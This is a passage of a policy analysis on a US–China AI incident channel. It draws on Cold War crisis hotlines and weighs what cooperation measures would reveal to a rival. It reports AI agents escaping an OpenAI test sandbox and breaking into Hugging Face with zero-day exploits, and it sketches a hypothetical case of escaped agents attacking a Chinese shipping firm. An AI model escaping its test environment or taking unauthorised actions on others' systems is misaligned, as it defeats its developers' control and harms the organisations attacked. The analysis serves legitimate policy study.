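| Definition of an incident | Sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Left for the dialogue to agree | None published |
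| Trigger | Voluntary notice under a three-tier framework | Procedures left for the dialogue to agree | None published |
| Operator | State Department with CAISI; Chinese Foreign Ministry with the internet regulator | Coordinating group and subgroups | None named |
| Routine contact | Regular exchanges between emergencies | Regular meetings and information sharing | Separate dialogue, with an exchange due in November |
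| Review after an incident | Not specified | Joint consultation and review | None announced |

Neither government has reported that the channel is working or that it has been used. The 1963 hotline opened 71 days after the two delegations signed the memorandum. By December 5, 2026, 71 days had passed since the White House announced the AI incident channel. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1963 negotiators had settled the technical details before they signed. Even so, it shows that the 2026 agreement is at an earlier stage than the "hotline" label in many news stories suggests.

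Choosing who runs the channel may be difficult. Bessent and He negotiated it alongside tariffs, and neither runs any of the agencies that Elmgren and Koh recommended. If the channel stays with trade officials, a tariff dispute could easily interrupt it. Handing it to diplomats and regulators would separate it from trade, but their agencies would first have to agree on who is in charge.

### The rivalry of the same autumn

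While negotiating the channel, the two governments were also trying harder to keep their AI technology from each other. On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is common and not in itself illegal, but the leading American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

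A day later, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Within two weeks, Bessent was offering China an alert system. Schelling would have found these positions consistent, since a government can try to win a race and still want to hear about a rival's accidents.

On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but would exempt technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The incident channel is also supposed to address misuse, but here China proposed to deal with it alone.

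The dispute over advanced chips also continued. The United States restricts their sale to China, and loosening the restrictions was one of Xi's main requests in September, according to Roytburg. On December 3, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing that he now believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

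Keeping chip controls out of the New York talks probably made the channel easier to agree on. China did not publicly demand a concession on chips in return, which is some evidence against Elmgren and Koh's fear.

The separation is imperfect, because some incidents would involve the technology the two countries are competing over. Elmgren and Koh include the theft of a model by a third party among the risks that both governments share. If an American company discovered that somebody had copied the weights of its best model, American officials would have to decide whether to warn China before they knew whether a Chinese company had the weights.

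## What the Cold War record predicts for AI

Supporters of an AI incident channel often cite the hotline and the agreements that followed it. Two bitter rivals made accidental war less likely without ending their arms race, so perhaps the United States and China can do the same with AI. The comparison holds only if the conditions that helped the Cold War agreements also exist for AI:

1. Both governments see the same danger.
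2. The measure helps both about equally and reveals little.
3. Officials can notice an incident and work out what caused it.
4. The people who cause incidents answer to the governments that signed.
5. There is time to communicate.

Shared fear and equal gains mainly affect whether governments reach an agreement, while attribution, control and time affect whether it helps once something goes wrong. Washington and Beijing have already agreed to a channel, so doubts about how it would work matter more now.

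### A shared fear, up to a point

Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that states will join a confidence-building measure only if they interpret the risks in the same way. They warn against assuming that states share an interpretation of AI's risks.

The United States and China have some common ground. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios that his September talks with the Chinese covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as terrorists and other groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. Brown reported that he thought Beijing had only recently realized how powerful China's own open models were. Anyone can download and adapt those models, so somebody could turn one against China as easily as against the United States. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks this is enough to start with. He told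 Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*) that an alert system requires the two sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first.

However, Bessent was describing Chinese fears secondhand, and he had an agreement to promote. China's spy chief had warned in September about a different threat, the use of AI for information and "cognitive" warfare against the government, which an incident channel would not help with. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted Xi's call at the White House for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs, and Trump said he did not want new guardrails to make the United States lose its lead. Even Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants development to slow down, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, a fear Chinese officials can hardly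 share.

The superpowers did not fear identical things either, but in October 1962 both governments had reason to think nuclear war might be days away. The nearest AI equivalent is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, Basu (2026) ranked it among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. However, it was a serious failure at one company, not a confrontation between governments. The shared fear is probably strong enough to support a message link, but not much more.

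### What a notice gives away

A short notice of an incident seems to benefit both sides equally. Chinese engineers could not build a better model just because Washington told them that an American AI agent had disrupted a port.

An AI notice could still reveal more than a missile notice does. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about. Cross writes for a small AI news site, so the details need caution. But a useful warning about any such flaw would describe it so that others could fix it, and a rival's intelligence service could exploit it before they fixed it. The two governments could agree to leave such details out of the first message and send them to the software's maker. The notice would then be safer to send but less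 helpful to whoever was under attack.

The two countries might also have different amounts to report. American companies have the strongest models, so they may cause more of the early accidents. Chinese open models run on computers all over the world, so Beijing may have to answer for incidents its companies cannot see. Nobody knows whether the two burdens would be equal.

### Finding the source

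The Hugging Face breach supports both sides of the argument about attribution. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* reports that the attacker was a group of AI agents that had escaped a closed OpenAI test environment. Investigators eventually identified the source, which is encouraging. But Cross reports that the agents had been probing Hugging Face since May 13, two months before the main attack. Accounts also differ on how many agents took part. Lim and Kok give 700, and Cross gives at least 1,200.

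Developers can often see what happens on their own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted operations by criminals, spyware vendors and suspected state-sponsored groups between December 2025 and August 2026. State sponsorship can be hard to confirm this way, because a developer may see what a user is doing without knowing who employs him. If the user runs an open model on his own computers, the developer can't see what he is doing either.

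Intent is even harder to establish. If American agents damaged a Chinese network, the US government would say they had escaped from a test, whether or not it had sent them. Shoker and colleagues suggest that developers disclose known weaknesses in advance. If an American company had already reported that its agents sometimes leave their test environments, Chinese officials would have more reason to believe the explanation. But attackers could also use the published weaknesses.

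AI incidents are therefore harder for a rival to detect than a collision at sea, but easier than a false alarm on one country's own screens. The victim usually notices the damage eventually, but may have to rely on the other side to explain it. As with the 1971 agreement, we should expect governments to report mainly what they think their rivals will discover anyway.

### Who answers for the agents

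A Soviet captain who harassed an American ship worked for a government that had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. But OpenAI is a private company, and in practice the criminals in Anthropic's report do not answer to any government.

China has shown that it can hold its companies to account. Anthropic alleged in its September report that DeepSeek and Moonshot were routing sensitive user data to its Claude models. China's internet regulator then began investigating both companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. An American company had in effect alerted a Chinese regulator without an official channel. The case makes shared incident reports look a little more promising than they are, because the Chinese government was protecting its own data and had an obvious reason to act.

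American control is looser. Bessent told Axios that government reviews of new models were voluntary, but the administration could step in if a company went ahead despite safety concerns. He said people at the labs had to accept responsibility. Lim and Kok note that private companies have no part in the proposed alert system. Shoker and colleagues had argued for including them, though two of the four worked at OpenAI, which would gain a role.

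Neither government can answer for a criminal who has adapted an open model. But incidents like this, which neither country caused, might be the easiest to discuss through the channel, because neither side would have to admit fault. The channel may work worst when one government has to admit that it caused the incident.

### Months or minutes

If Cross's dates are right, OpenAI's agents spent two months probing Hugging Face, so even a warning sent by letter would have arrived in time. The operations in Anthropic's report also came to light over months.

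Military systems could leave far less time. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes the risk that a conflict could escalate at machine speed, before people can intervene. He is particularly concerned about missile warning. A military that trusted its software could remove some of the officers who check it, or keep officers who had stopped questioning it. Either way, there might be no officer like Stanislav Petrov to doubt a false alarm. A warning system would also have to learn from simulated attacks, since there are almost no real ones.

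Horowitz acknowledges that there is still very little evidence about how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. He expects governments to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. Schelling had made a similar point about submarines. The time available for a message depends largely on weapons and procedures that a government chose years earlier.

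For fast military encounters, advance notice is therefore more promising than an emergency call. Horowitz still favours an autonomous incidents agreement for this purpose and suggests building it on the existing US-Chinese maritime talks.

### Handling a weapon and developing a technology

A bigger difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that some of AI's danger comes from developing it. The Cold War agreements governed how armed forces handled weapons that already existed. The danger of a warhead in a silo depended on its locks, its crew and what its owners thought the enemy was doing. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running a research model during a test, so they did damage while OpenAI was still developing the technology.

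A message could help prevent accidental war because, as Schelling had pointed out, a government still had to decide to attack. An AI system that its developers could not control might cause enormous damage without any government deciding anything.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10 serious AI incidents a year. Each does $1 billion of damage and has a 1 percent chance of starting a confrontation between the United States and China. That gives $10 billion in damage and an expected 0.1 confrontations a year. A good channel might halve the expected number of confrontations to 0.05, but most of the damage would remain. If more capable systems then caused 30 incidents a year, the damage would rise to $30 billion and the expected number of confrontations to 0.15 (30 × 0.005). The channel would still be worth having, since there would be 0.3 confrontations without it, but both the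 damage and the risk of confrontation would be higher than before it opened.

Some analysts think the race itself is the main danger. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, they said that the two countries risked driving humanity "off a cliff". If they are right, an incident channel addresses a secondary problem. When asked about executives who fear losing control of their models, Bessent said they should slow down. That leaves the decision to the companies, and the channel does not require them to slow down.

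Nuclear testing is the closest Cold War parallel to AI, because a test is part of developing a weapon and can harm people in other countries. In 1963 the superpowers agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. They needed a treaty that restricted testing itself, and they kept testing underground.

The best reply is that information about incidents could change how companies develop AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and miss whatever companies keep private. If both countries collected better reports in compatible formats, a developer in Beijing could change its tests after one failed in San Francisco, before making the same mistake.

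This has a precedent in the annual naval reviews, after which the US Navy changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers. The evidence for AI is slight. Cross reports that OpenAI slowed its research after the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI was responding to its own failure, so this does not show that a company would slow down because of a rival's. A developer would also need to know why the rival's failure happened, which is the information companies and governments will be most reluctant to share.

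Incident data could therefore make development safer, but only if notices contain more than the fact that something went wrong. Bessent expects the US-Chinese dialogue to lead to an exchange of testing methods. That would address development more directly than an alert after an accident, and the other side would also learn more from it.

### Which measures would help a rival

The table arranges possible AI measures by how much they could help one country more than the other. The ratings are rough judgments, based partly on two studies of what countries might reveal by cooperating.

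| Measure | What a rival could gain | Likely gap between the two sides' gains |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Knowledge of an unfixed software flaw, if the notice describes one | Very small |
| Shared definitions | Almost nothing | Very small |
| Risk-management protocols | Experience of running safety rules | Small |
| Evaluation methods | Ways to draw out a model's abilities, or tests to train it on | Small to large, depending on the subject |
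| Technical safety methods | Techniques that also make models more useful or efficient | Often large |
| Limits on development | A chance to catch up, or to keep a lead | Largest |

By Grieco's formula, agreements should come from the top of the table first, where this gap is smallest.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concluded that incident reporting and risk-management protocols were a safer option than technical cooperation. It also suggested that the United States could learn from China, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting.

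Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation would advance AI everywhere, help a rival in particular, expose other secrets or create an opening for sabotage. They judged protocols relatively safe because the parties mostly write down what they already know. One example is a common definition of an AI incident, which would have to specify how serious an event must be and who should hear about it. Definitions can still become political, since governments and companies often use international standards to promote their own interests.

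Evaluation methods are harder to classify. To test whether a model can do something dangerous, evaluators look for ways to bring out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which testers found useful and developers later built into their systems. RAND similarly warned that a test of a model's ability to conduct cyberattacks could help someone train another model to conduct them. Tests for false or biased content carry much less risk.

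Shoker and colleagues were more optimistic, arguing that testing can show what a model does without revealing how its makers built it. That is true of many test results, but methods are harder to share. An American tester could tell China that a model had failed a biological safety test without handing over the questions. If the two governments soon exchange detailed methods for testing dangerous abilities, the concern about leaks will have mattered less than RAND expected.

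Technical safety methods raise the same difficulty as the complex nuclear locks that Ding studied. RAND's two main examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback and interpretability research. Human feedback trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, whatever values those people hold. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's inner workings, and it has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to Chinese companies because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. The feedback example is weaker because companies in both countries already use the technique.

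RAND also considered the objection that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway. It answered that even a few months' lead could matter if progress became much faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping a new technique secret, but not for refusing to discuss one that is already public.

Neither study rates limits on development, but the same reasoning applies, because almost any simple limit would favour one side. If both countries stopped at today's level, the United States would keep its lead, and if only the United States paused, China would catch up. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could hold it back, and Trump's comments about guardrails reflect the opposite concern.

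Each government would also have to check that the other was obeying a limit. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification relatively promising for cooperation between rivals, because confirming how much computing power a company used, for example, would not improve its model. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. But inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security, and a dishonest partner could build a hidden flaw into the verification tools. Publishing the tools for outsiders to examine would reduce the risk of a hidden flaw.

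The measures that are easiest to accept do the least about the dangers of development. A large enough shared danger could make governments accept a wider gap, but they would have to recognize the danger before it did irreparable harm.

### From a failed test to a reply

In a hypothetical example, a group of AI agents escapes during testing at an American company and starts breaking into a Chinese shipping firm's computers.

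| Hours since escape | What should happen | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | The shipping firm notices and tells Chinese officials | It assumes ordinary criminals are responsible, or hides the problem |
| 20 | The American company discovers that its agents have escaped | Its records are incomplete, or nobody is watching the test |
| 24 | The company tells the US government | It has no clear duty to report, and its lawyers advise waiting |
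| 30 | American officials approve a message to Beijing | They cannot agree who decides, or fear embarrassment |
| 31 | A Chinese duty officer acknowledges it | The officer lacks permission to reply, or the message reaches the wrong office |
| 36 | Chinese technical staff check the explanation and believe it | They suspect an attack and treat the message as a cover story |
| 40 | China replies, and both sides help to shut the agents down | The reply omits the technical details, or the agents have already spread |

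In a useful first message, American officials would name the affected systems, say whether the company still controlled any of the agents, and explain what it was doing to stop them. They would also ask for specific help, such as a list of the internet addresses used to attack the Chinese firm. They could write most of this in advance, as the superpowers did with their coded messages in 1976, and let a duty officer send it without waiting for the president.

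If each of the seven steps had a 90 percent chance of success and the steps were independent, the whole sequence would succeed about 48 percent of the time (0.9⁷). If the company had only a 50 percent chance of telling its government, the figure would fall to about 27 percent. The steps are not actually independent, because a frightened government will push harder at all of them. The calculation still suggests that a better cable would do little if the main weakness is that the company might not tell its government.

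China could shorten the sequence by asking first. At hour 6, its officials might know only that the attack was coming from American servers, but they could ask Washington to investigate. American officials could then contact the companies that might be responsible. A channel for questions would therefore be useful even if companies were slow to admit responsibility.

Regular practice would reveal some of the failures beforehand. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) favours a habit of talking before an emergency. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up an alert system, but he doubted they would use it effectively. Both views fit the record of American calls to China. The equipment worked, but officials had not established, or did not want, a routine for answering.

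### Four predictions and how to test them

The Cold War record covers one pair of rivals and a handful of agreements, so it supports only rough predictions. The percentages below are subjective estimates.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and Beijing will have a working AI incident channel by the end of 2027 | 70 percent | Neither government has named an office to run it by then |
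| Routine use will help such channels survive disputes | 60 percent | Regularly used channels close in the next serious dispute, while similar but rarely used ones stay open |
| Competition over AI will continue despite the channel | 95 percent | Either government gives up a major advantage and credits the channel |
| Limits on development will require other causes | 80 percent | The two countries agree on serious limits without a major scare, a new way to verify them or much better relations |

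The first prediction is fairly hopeful because a basic channel costs little and gives neither side much of an advantage. The main reason for doubt is the joint warning center in Moscow, which never opened despite a signed agreement. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be an early chance to name the people in charge of the channel.

The evidence on whether routine use helps a channel last is mixed. Washington and Moscow kept exchanging launch notices during the war in Ukraine, but they stopped exchanging New START notices, which were just as routine. Routine use probably helps only if both governments still value the information exchanged.

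The safest prediction is that competition will continue. The superpowers added thousands of warheads after opening the hotline, and Harjani expects companies in both countries to keep seeking an advantage.

The prediction about limits needs the most careful test because people can always find some other cause afterwards, so the table lists the likely causes in advance. If a major AI accident led to limits, that would fit the prediction. But if the two countries agreed on limits after several calm years of exchanging incident reports, and the negotiators said those exchanges had persuaded them, supporters of the channel would have been right to expect more from it than the Cold War record suggests.
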